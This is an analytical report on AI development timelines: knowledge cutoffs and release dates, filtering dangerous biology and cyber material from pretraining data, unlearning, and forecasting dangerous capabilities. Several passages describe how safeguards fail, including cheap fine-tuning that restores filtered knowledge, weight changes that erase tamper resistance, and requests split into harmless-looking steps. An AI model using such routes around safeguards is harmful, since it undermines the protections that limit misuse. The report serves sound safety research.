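Pęzik and colleagues interpret a double break as a sign of separate training phases. They suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained Sonnet 4 on text up to early 2023 and then trained it further on a smaller amount of newer data. This is possible, and a late addition like this would separate a stated cutoff from a freeze. But their table gives a strong reason to doubt this explanation for the 2023 break. At least eleven of the models they tested, from nine different developers, have their first break on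 either 19 or 26 February 2023, including Llama 3.1 from mid-2024 and Kimi K2 from mid-2025. Nine companies did not all freeze their corpora in the same fortnight, so it is more likely that the questions get harder around then, or that the public web data all these companies use gets thinner.

The later breaks are more useful because they differ between developers but agree among models from the same developer. DeepSeek states no cutoff for its V3 model, but it built three of the tested models on V3's base. Their last breaks fall on 1, 15 and 22 July 2024, which suggests the method is precise to within a few weeks. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, 157 to 178 days after those dates, and documented 54 days of pretraining. The other 103 to 124 days must cover preparation, post-training, testing and any time between the newest data and the freeze. This is probably the best-supported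 estimate for any model, because outsiders measured one end of the gap and the developer documented the longest step.

### Two cutoffs in one model

A single model can have two knowledge cutoffs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives March 2026 as the knowledge cutoff but adds that in some domains the model's knowledge may be limited to January 2025, "in line with the Gemini 3 Model Family". The Gemini 3 Pro card also lists January 2025 as the cutoff.

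Probably the family's main corpus ends in January 2025 and Google later trained on newer material in selected fields. Google doesn't describe how it did this, so this is an inference, but it is hard to think of another way for a model's knowledge to extend 14 months further in some subjects than in others.

The estimated gap to the card's publication in August is four to five months if counted from the end of March 2026, and 18 to 19 months if counted from the end of January 2025. An outsider who picked the wrong date would be off by more than a year, and had little chance of noticing before August. Google built Gemini 3.7 Flash on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* mentions only March 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* also includes the warning.

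Neither interval equals the actual gap. The shorter one starts from text that probably arrived after the main corpus froze. The longer one starts from the newest text in that corpus, which may be months older than the freeze, and it includes the time Google spent on earlier models in the family. The longer interval is still the better warning of how long it may take to measure the effects of a decision about the data mix. If Google chose most of Gemini 3.7 Flash's training data for the original Gemini 3 run, it made that choice before it tested Gemini 3 Pro in autumn 2025, at least nine months before the Flash model card appeared.

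Google's statement can also be used to test LLMLagBench. If the benchmark were extended into 2026, it should show Gemini 3.7 Flash doing well up to January 2025, noticeably worse for the next 14 months, and very badly after March 2026. A drop after January 2025 that doesn't appear in other companies' models would be good evidence that the method can detect late additions.

### Cutoffs and releases from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

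The dates below come from the developers, sometimes through third parties. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* give both the cutoff and release dates, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the cutoff to the day. Pęzik and colleagues collected the cutoffs for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Grok 3 from the developers' pages. The dates for GPT-5.2 are the least direct, because they come from a reseller's listing, OhMyGPT's *gpt-5.2*.

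Where a developer gives only a month for the cutoff, the range runs from the last day of that month to the first.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | September 2021 | 14 March 2023 | 530–559 |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 4 March 2024 | 186–216 |
| GPT-4o | 1 October 2023 | 13 May 2024 | 225 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | 19 February 2025 | 81–110 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 291–321 |
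| GPT-5.2 | 31 August 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 102 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 129–159 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 54–84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 63–92 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 126 |

The median is 128 days at the short end of the ranges and 143 at the long end, or between four and five months.

The interval has shortened. At the short end, the median is 225 days for the three models released up to mid-2024, 102 for the three from 2025 and 95 for the four from 2026. Every 2026 model has a shorter interval than every model released before 2025. Most of the decrease had happened by 2025, and Grok 3, released that February, had an interval of 81 days. With only ten models, the difference between 102 and 95 is not meaningful.

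The estimated gap also depends on which models are chosen. Anthropic gives Haiku 5.5 the same June 2026 cutoff as Fable 5.1, but Anthropic (2026) dates Haiku 5.5's release to October. Replacing Fable 5.1 with Haiku 5.5 would lengthen the gap in that row by a month without any change in how the company works.

### Why the interval fell

A shorter interval could mean that developers now measure a model's capabilities sooner after freezing the corpus, or that they add newer data later in training, which moves the stated cutoff without shortening the actual gap. Both have happened, and the addition of newer data seems to account for more of the decrease.

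GPT-4 is the only model in the table with a published date between the start and end of the interval. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, 305 to 335 days into the 530-day interval, which leaves 195 to 225 days after training. The step lengths in the previous section imply that a 2026 developer needs 7 to 18 weeks (49 to 126 days) for everything after the base model, roughly 70 to 175 days less than GPT-4 took. The interval fell by 435 days between GPT-4 and the 2026 median, so faster post-training and testing explain between a sixth and two fifths of the drop.

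The rest would have to come from data preparation and pretraining. Subtracting the shortest possible 49 days for the later steps from the 2026 median of 95 days leaves 46 days for both. That is about a seventh of what GPT-4 took, even though training runs were generally getting longer over this period. Extra chips can shorten a run, but it is hard to believe that data preparation and pretraining became seven times faster for the largest models.

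The meaning of the cutoffs probably changed too. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI gave September 2021 as the point where the vast majority of the pretraining data ended, and acknowledged a small amount of newer data. If Anthropic had described Opus 5 that way, it might have given a date some months before May. GPT-4's interval probably overstates its gap, because OpenAI must have spent some time between collecting the text and freezing the corpus. The intervals for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 probably understate theirs. If so, the true gap shrank much less than the table suggests.

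Anthropic's two summer 2026 releases give the cleanest comparison, since they are versions of the same product. Fable 5 had an interval of 129 days, and Fable 5.1, released 84 days later, had one of 63. If a faster process caused the drop, Anthropic would have had to halve the interval in under three months, while also pausing some training for several weeks after security incidents. Late data explains the same numbers without a faster process. Fable 5.1 fits the 84-day minimum only if its main corpus froze by about 9 June and already contained text from that month.

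OpenAI could have met GPT-6 Astra's published dates without adding data after it froze the corpus. It must already have had a strong version of the model when it announced its preliminary cyber finding on 7 August, 99 days after the cutoff. Subtracting a week for preparation and six weeks for training after pretraining leaves 50 days for pretraining. Axios reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for what it called its largest-ever training run. If those chips were like Beam's and ran at Beam's 21% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform about 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 50 days, roughly 70 times what Beam needed. A run of that size could have started from a corpus frozen at the beginning of May. A run twice as large would suggest that OpenAI froze the corpus earlier and added the April data later.

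### The typical length of the gap

For a frontier model trained from a newly frozen corpus in 2026, the best central estimate of the gap is about six months, with four to nine months plausible. This is an inference from three kinds of evidence. The middle of the step ranges is 177 days. DeepSeek-V3's last knowledge breaks fall 157 to 178 days before its release. Among the models in the table whose whole range is above the 84-day minimum, GPT-5.2 has the shortest interval, at 102 days, which is close enough to the minimum that late data may have shortened it. The intervals are 126 to 159 days for Fable 5 and Astra, and 186 to 225 days for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o.

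These figures agree less closely than they seem to. The step ranges are partly based on guesses, and V3 is a 2024 model with very little post-training by current standards. A corpus can also freeze weeks after its newest document, which makes the estimates from cutoffs too long. Any late data makes them too short, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much the two errors cancel out.

Anyone who plans from the table's median of a little over four months will probably underestimate the gap by about two months. A developer that freezes a corpus at the start of January 2027 should expect its final assessment around the end of June, and should be able to absorb a delay until the end of September. If the developer is instead adding to an older base model, most of the data choices were made earlier, and the gap began when that model's corpus was frozen.

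## Why the data must be chosen before the model can be tested

Developers have to choose the data before they can fully test the model, because a model's capabilities depend on its data and the full test needs the trained model. The gap of about six months would matter much less without this constraint. By the time evaluators find that a model gives too much help with biological weapons, the text it learned from has already shaped its weights. Switching to a different corpus means repeating pretraining, post-training and most of the testing, which together make up nearly all of the gap.

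Examining the data in advance cannot replace testing the trained model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that Anthropic tried for detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best one, which prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to flag such text, scored 0.96 on a set of test documents, where 1 would mean flagging every harmful document and nothing else. The researchers then combined it with a classifier that needed less compute and filtered a real corpus. Only after pretraining models on that corpus did they find that these models scored slightly higher on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that the test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real pretraining text.

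*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) questions whether developers can choose data filters in advance based on how well they expect them to work. So when developers freeze the corpus, they don't know whether the model will need a filter and can't be sure that a given filter will work.

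### Adding knowledge is easier than removing it

Filtering out too much data is easier to fix than filtering out too little, because a developer can cheaply train the model on the missing text later. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out the viral proteins, and then fine-tuned the models on what they had removed. Their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, caught up with an unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences after 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip, which costs $47 to $79.

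Language models catch up quickly too. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a model of about 1 billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens, after removing the documents with the most medical content. The filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's prediction error on such papers, or one token for every 200,000 in pretraining. A full recovery probably takes more, since a model can get better at predicting the style of medical papers without learning much medicine.

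A developer can train a copy of the filtered model on the excluded data and keep the original. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call this model branching in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained an 800-million-parameter base model on general text and then fine-tuned branches on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The branches did about as well in these fields as models trained on the same data from the start. A company could offer the virology branch to vetted scientists and the filtered model to everyone else.

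Filtering out too little is much harder to fix. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that once a base model has a capability, removing it is "extremely hard". Many "unlearning" methods train a finished model to stop showing some knowledge, but a little fine-tuning usually brings the knowledge back.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee, Foote and colleagues, suggests that the data must be chosen before training because later training can suppress what a model learned without removing it. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs on both English and Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, so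 the knowledge was apparently still in its weights. A new model with random weights, trained to imitate the English-only model in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

Robust removal therefore seems to require rebuilding much of the model. The best method Lee and colleagues found damages all the weights and then retrains the model to imitate an unlearned version of itself. At the strongest setting, the removal was as hard to reverse as if the model had been retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60–80% as much compute as that retraining. For the 72-day pretraining run in the earlier example, that would take 43 to 58 days. The test used very small models, so the percentage may differ at full size.

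Glarou and Jaggi made recovery harder by training their model to do badly on medical text at regular intervals during pretraining. This raised the fine-tuning needed for recovery about 20-fold, from 0.1 million to 2.09 million tokens. But developers have to start this during pretraining too, so they must still decide before the test.

### Two filtering experiments

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the most detailed public test of filtering dangerous biology out of pretraining data. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data with extra science and question-answering material.

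For the filtered models, the researchers compiled a list of 6,178 terms typical of papers on dangerous biology and dropped every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the web documents. One version used the same list for the mid-training data. Another added a small classifier, which restored some of the mid-training documents that the list had flagged. Even the version that used the most compute added less than 1% to the training compute.

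The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that isn't itself dangerous but that someone working on a weapon might need. Three other language models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone, so the researchers dropped those, leaving 868. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the options.

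| Model | Four-option questions (chance is 25%) | Answers rated separately | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Term list in both stages | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Term list, plus classifier in mid-training | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

The filtered models lost much of their knowledge of dangerous biology and almost nothing else. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning for two passes (305 million tokens) over 24,453 papers on the dangerous topics, some of which the question writers had used as sources. *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by EleutherAI, the non-profit that led the work, reports that the filtered models improved but were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. An unfiltered model with a safeguard added after training returned to the unfiltered level after only a little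 fine-tuning.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 and conclude that someone could reverse the filter for under $100. That conclusion seems too strong, because the filtered models hadn't fully caught up by the end of the run. But they are right that the compute is trivial. Pretraining one of these models took about 15,600 chip-hours, and they estimate that a fine-tuning run takes about 10.

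Good data is harder to get than compute. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and an outsider who wanted material on real weapons would probably have to pay more. The developer can keep the documents it removed, so it can add the knowledge back more easily than anyone else, which is what a developer deciding under uncertainty would want.

There is some doubt about how much of the resistance comes from the missing data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that changes to the weights that took little compute and left the models' outputs the same could erase or even reverse the filtered models' advantage in a short fine-tuning attack.

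In a similar experiment at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and one on data without the documents that a classifier scored as harmful. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. At the "medium" model size, which they don't define further, filtering cut accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points.

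Anthropic describes this as a 33% relative reduction. The raw score fell by 2.9 points, or about 9%, but a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. The company therefore compares how far each model scores above chance:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 = 33%

Subtracting chance is reasonable, but it makes the result more sensitive to noise because both differences are small. If the two margins are independent standard errors, the 33% reduction has a margin of about 6 points. The same formula gives reductions of 42% and 50% for the two filtered models in the table. The experiments used different questions and models, so those percentages don't show which filter is better.

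Neither experiment shows that a filter would keep a frontier model below a threshold. The unfiltered models scored only 9 and 18 points above chance, so they knew little about the subject. Mythos 5.1, by contrast, beat human experts by a wide margin on a virology test. In Rathi and Radford's tests, filtering had a larger effect on bigger models, but those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and it isn't clear whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

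The questions are also a weak measure of the ability to cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original question set, so they cleaned it up. Even the cleaned version tests factual recall, whereas thresholds concern whether a model can help someone through a long, difficult project.

Filtering also does little about information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. An agent with web search could find such material itself, though a person could too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends several layers of defence partly for this reason.

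Filtering may be even harder for cyberattacks. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), filtering works for entire scientific fields but not for narrower topics, and nobody knows whether it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. Astra crossed its highest threshold in cyberattacks, so the best evidence for filtering comes from outside the field that caused OpenAI the most trouble in 2026.

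### A worked decision

Suppose that on the freeze date a developer has to decide whether to filter out a broad set of biology papers.

Filtering makes the model less useful to scientists, and the developer judges this loss as bad as losing 18 days on its training cluster. If the developer doesn't filter and the finished model unexpectedly crosses a threshold, it will have to restart with a filtered corpus. Restarting takes 90 days, with 72 days for pretraining and two and a half weeks to prepare the new corpus and redo some of the later work.

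Write p for the chance that the unfiltered model crosses the threshold. Filtering costs 18 days whatever happens, and not filtering costs 90 × p days on average. Filtering is the better choice if

p > 18 / 90 = 20%

| Chance of crossing | Cost of filtering | Expected cost of not filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 days | 9 days |
| 20% | 18 days | 18 days |
| 30% | 18 days | 27 days |
| 50% | 18 days | 45 days |

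The developer therefore needs a probability by the freeze date, which usually means a forecast from the results of earlier models. The forecast only has to be precise enough to decide whether to filter. If the plausible range is 30% to 60%, filtering is the better choice throughout that range, but if it is 10% to 35%, the developer needs a better estimate.

The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If the filter has only a 50% chance of keeping the model below the threshold, the developer spends 18 days on filtering and may still have to restart. Filtering then makes sense only if p is above 18 / (0.5 × 90) = 40%. A restart that repeats all nine weeks of later training would add 135 days, which lowers the original break-even point to 13%.

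The option to add data later lowers it too. Suppose the developer can put the biology papers back into a copy of the finished model at a total cost of 6 days, test the copy, and release it if it stays below the threshold. Filtering then costs 18 days if the full model would have crossed and 6 if it wouldn't. It is the better choice when

18p + 6(1 − p) < 90p

which means p above about 8%. If the filter also has only a 50% chance of working, the break-even point is about 18%, close to where it started.

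The 18 days are the hardest number to justify. Roland and colleagues measure a loss of ability as the share of the original training compute that would have given the same result. By that measure, their filtered models kept 99% on general text, a loss of less than a day in a 72-day run. But they removed only about 1% of the data, and the loss mainly affects users who need the missing subject. A company with many customers in drug development might reasonably put the loss far above 18 days, while one that sells mainly coding tools might put it near zero.

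### Waiting for the previous model's results

A developer could also postpone the freeze until it has tested its previous model, which would improve the forecast. The same example gives an upper limit on how long a delay is worthwhile.

At p = 20%, the developer expects to lose 18 days whichever option it picks. If it knew whether the new model would cross, it would filter only when necessary, in 20% of cases, and lose 3.6 days on average. Knowing would therefore save an average of 14.4 days. It would save less at any other probability, for example 7.2 days at 10% and 10.8 days at 40%, because the developer is already more confident about the right choice.

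In this example, the developer should never wait more than about two weeks if each day of waiting uses up a day of cluster time. The real limit is shorter, because the previous model's results are an imperfect guide to the next one. Two weeks might cover the end of a round of testing. But suppose the previous corpus froze in January, the final assessment of the model trained on it is due at the end of June, and the next corpus is ready in April. Waiting would take about 90 days, as long as the restart the developer was trying to avoid.

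Waiting costs less if the chips have other work to do, such as reinforcement learning for a different model. If waiting wastes only half of the cluster's value, the limit doubles to about four weeks, which is still much shorter than the gap.

Roland and colleagues propose a way to postpone only the decision about what to remove. Their method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject, and text on that subject mainly trains that module. After training, the developer can switch off a module and get a model close to one that never saw that subject's data. One run can therefore replace several filtered runs, and the developer can test the versions before choosing between them.

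This would weaken the case for deciding everything at the freeze, but the developer would still have to choose the subjects and label the data beforehand. Roland and colleagues tested the method only on models of up to 5 billion parameters and don't know whether the separation survives post-training. The method also removes less when many labels are missing. With half the data unlabelled, the model with its modules switched off was as good at the restricted subjects as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute. Ordinary filtering removed less, leaving a model as good at those subjects as one trained with 85% of the compute.

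### Safeguards applied after training

Developers can object that the choice of data matters less than this suggests, because they can deal with a dangerous capability after training. They can train the model to refuse, run classifiers on its inputs and outputs, and limit who gets access. Developers largely did this in 2026. OpenAI, for example, limited access to Astra and did not change the corpus.

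The objection is partly right for a company that hosts its own model. If the company would respond to a crossing by spending 30 days on better safeguards instead of 90 days on a restart, filtering makes sense only if p is above 18 / 30 = 60%. Many developers would then keep the biology papers, which would also make their models more useful for medicine.

But safeguards have to work for as long as the model is available. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on them succeed less often than they used to, though still relatively often, and that users can sometimes get around them by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking steps. Safeguards also do little once someone else has the weights, because that person can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. A company that plans to publish its weights, or fears that a capable attacker will steal them, should therefore use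 close to the full restart cost in the calculation.

Filtering and later safeguards can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues combined their filter with "circuit breaking", a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. Models with both safeguards resisted answering biology questions even with the relevant abstract in the prompt, where filtering alone had failed. Every combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model on biology papers and gave it the abstract.

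## Forecasting a model's dangerous capabilities at the freeze date

The 20% break-even point in the worked decision above is useful only if the developer can estimate the chance that the model will cross the threshold. That estimate has to come from smaller models, earlier models, or people who know what the developer is about to try.

A planner would normally start by predicting training loss, which is the easiest thing to predict, and then try to estimate the model's skills from it. Next, the planner would extend the trend from earlier models, and finally turn to expert judgement. The later methods address dangerous capabilities more directly but rely on less data.

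### Predicting training loss

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged over a large amount of text. It falls so smoothly as compute grows that researchers can fit a curve to it, known as a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this one:

loss(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, and the developer fits a, b and c to results from small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove.

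Suppose a developer trains three small models with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the compute planned for the full run, and their losses are 1.50, 1.38 and 1.28. The first tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 0.12 and the second by 0.10, or roughly 80% as much. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase cuts the loss by that same fraction of the previous cut. The full run should therefore cut another 0.08 and finish at 1.20.

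OpenAI extrapolated much further than this, from small models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results, and tested the forecast on internal code that GPT-4 had not trained on. The actual loss was very close to the forecast.

A 2022 formula from researchers at DeepMind separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

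loss(N, D) = c + u / N^r + v / D^s

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. With this version a developer can compare a bigger model on less text with a smaller model on more text.

Both formulas assume that only scale changes, while the training method and data mix stay the same. At the freeze date, however, the planner is trying to choose the mix, so each candidate mix needs its own curve.

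Loss is also an average over all the text, so it indicates little about performance on any one subject. Filtering barely hurt Roland and colleagues' models on general text, for example. A planner could forecast the average loss almost perfectly and still not know how good the model will be at virology.

### From loss to skills

OpenAI also tried to forecast a skill directly. It used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python, and fitted

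−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a given problem, and α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rates rise towards 100%. The main assumption is that pass rates follow this curve at all model sizes, including those nobody has trained yet.

OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the other forecasts were nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

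The 15 problems that OpenAI set aside matter more to a safety planner than that miss. Nobody can estimate a pass rate for a problem that a small model never solves, so OpenAI limited the method to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. Dangerous capabilities tend to resemble the hard problems. For example, if no small model can write a working exploit, there are no nonzero pass rates to fit a curve to.

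The report also gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. The task is to judge whether a bet was worth taking when the outcome went against the odds. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI reported no advance forecast for the bar exam either, on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%.

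### Are sudden gains real?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected tasks on which small models scored at about chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that most of the jumps came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Under such a rule, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets a ten-token answer right with probability p^10.

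| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column can rise steadily from one model to the next while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On this view, a forecaster should predict the smooth quantity in the left column first, then convert it to the one in the right.

I think that is good statistical advice, but it's less reassuring than it sounds, because harm often depends on the all-or-nothing quantity.

 

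An attacker needs the whole exploit to work, and a model's number of complete exploits can rise much faster than its average progress towards one. Anthropic measured both with ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser and counts how many of 16 steps towards a full attack it completes. When testers prompted the models to keep trying, the average rose from 5.6 steps for Claude Opus 4.8 to 10.1 for Opus 5, while the number of complete attacks rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity, so a planner looking only at the training plan would have had little warning of this increase.

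A similar calculation can be done for biology. Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* notes that the protocols averaged about ten critical failures without a model, five with an earlier Opus model and four with Mythos Preview. If failures occur independently, the chance that a protocol has none is e^(−m), where m is the average number of failures. That chance is 0.7% when the average is five, 2% at four, 14% at two and 37% at one. A forecast of "three failures, give or take one" therefore covers success rates from 2% to 14%. The independence assumption could also be badly wrong, since one failure that nobody avoids would keep the true rate at zero.

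*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces part of the difficulty of predicting skills from loss to multiple-choice tests. A model gets a question right only if it gives the correct answer more probability than each wrong one, so a forecaster must also predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, and these changes are noisy.

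*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends the method to tests in which the model writes out a solution. It compares scaling laws based on compute, on parameters and tokens, and on the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution, and finds that they predict the largest model's performance about equally well. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the information in the prompt as a second variable alongside compute. All of this work covers ordinary benchmarks. It improves the curves where small models already have some of the skill, but doesn't help with the planner's hardest cases, where they have none.

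### Extending the trend

Earlier full-size models are the only direct evidence of what full-size training produces, so a planner will probably rely on them most. The simplest formula is a straight line:

forecast score = S + g × h

where S is the last tested model's score, g is the average gain per month, and h is the forecast horizon, the time from that model's final assessment to the planned model's. It assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace.

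A line needs a single scale, and individual benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models score near 100%. Anthropic therefore uses its own version of an index from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The usual form of the model is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the test, and k sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The fitting procedure estimates abilities and difficulties together, so two models can share a scale without having taken all the same tests. Anthropic fitted the first version to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks.

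Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, is set at 130 on the scale. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 in September 2026, so the company's best models gained about 32 points in a little over 26 months, or about 1.2 points a month. The 95% interval for a single model is typically about 8 to 11 points wide, which is at least six months of progress at that rate.

A planner could extend the length of tasks that models can complete instead. The formula is then exponential:

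task length = H × 2^(h / D)

where H is the longest task that the last model could do reliably and D is the doubling time. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, found in 2025 that D had been about seven months since 2019. Over a 10-month horizon that multiplies task length by 2.7. If the doubling time were four months, the same horizon would multiply it by 5.7.

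Neither scale has a marked threshold for danger, so someone has to decide which score counts as dangerous. In July, Anthropic could not statistically distinguish Opus 5 from Mythos 5 on its index, but Mythos 5 completed 132 full attacks on ExploitBench and Opus 5 completed 99.

### A worked forecast

In an invented example, the last tested model scored 150 on an index, the trend is 2.5 points a month, and the developer's experts think the threshold is at 175. This trend is about twice as fast as the one on Anthropic's index. Each month's progress departs from the trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If these departures are independent, their variances add up, and the forecast's standard error after h months is 2.5 × √h points.

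The chance of crossing is the share of a normal distribution that lies above 175. Dividing the distance to the threshold by the standard error gives

z = (150 + 2.5h − 175) / (2.5√h) = (h − 10) / √h

and a normal table converts z into a probability.

| Horizon | Forecast score | Standard error | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 162.5 | 5.6 | 1% |
| 7 months | 167.5 | 6.6 | 13% |
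| 8 months | 170 | 7.1 | 24% |
| 10 months | 175 | 7.9 | 50% |
| 12 months | 180 | 8.7 | 72% |

The chance reaches the 20% break-even point at about 7.7 months, so the developer should keep the biology papers at 7 months and filter them out at 10 months, when the chance is well above 20%.

A three-week delay can therefore change the decision even if the model and the threshold stay the same. At a 7-month horizon, a trend of 2.8 points a month instead of 2.5 would also raise the chance to 20%, as would a one-off jump of two points.

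### Expert judgement

Experts can adjust a forecast for things the trend leaves out. One way to do this without throwing the trend away is to update the odds:

new odds = old odds × R

The odds are p / (1 − p), and R is how many times more likely the experts' evidence would be if the model were going to cross the threshold than if it weren't. A 13% chance is odds of about 0.15. If staff know about a new training method and think R is 2, the odds double to about 0.30 and the chance rises to 23%. An R of 1.7 would reach the break-even point.

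The method assumes that the trend doesn't already reflect the evidence. Companies find new training methods all the time, and the slope already includes their average effect, so only an unusually large advance should count. The method also assumes that people can judge R, and there isn't much evidence that they can.

The published evidence on staff judgement mostly concerns models that staff have already used, and they tend to overestimate those models. Anthropic asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question's meaning with the respondents, as they had for the previous model. Staff also made several early claims that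 Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, but on checking, each contribution turned out to be smaller than it first seemed or different in kind.

Insiders know things that can't be inferred from a trend. Anthropic traced Mythos Preview's gains to specific advances by human researchers, which it won't describe publicly. Anyone who knew about those advances when the corpus froze could have raised the forecast, but their dates aren't public and some may have come later.

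### How forecasts would have done in 2026

Mythos Preview is the best public test of trend forecasting, because Anthropic concluded that the model's gains were above the previous trend. When the company split its trend line at one of the three preceding models, the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which model it chose. Anthropic warned that the error bars were large and that it didn't know whether the change would last.

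A planner who froze a corpus in the autumn of 2025 and extrapolated the trend from earlier models would have underestimated the new model's capabilities. It was less clear how to adjust the next forecast, because Mowshowitz took the result as a sign that acceleration had begun, while Anthropic attributed it to a human discovery that might not recur.

The later models allow a rough check.

| Model | Date of card | Index score when first published | Score recalculated in September |
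|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.9 (published in June) | |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 162.0 | 162.0 |

Suppose the old slope was one point a month, which is a guess slightly below the long-run average. Extending the steeper slopes from Mythos Preview's score for the 4.8 months to September gives a forecast between 168 and 180, while extending the old slope gives 164. Mythos 5.1 scored 162, so the steeper slopes overshot by 6 to 18 points and the old slope by about 2. Recalculation lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points between June and September, so some of that 2-point gap may come from a change in scoring.

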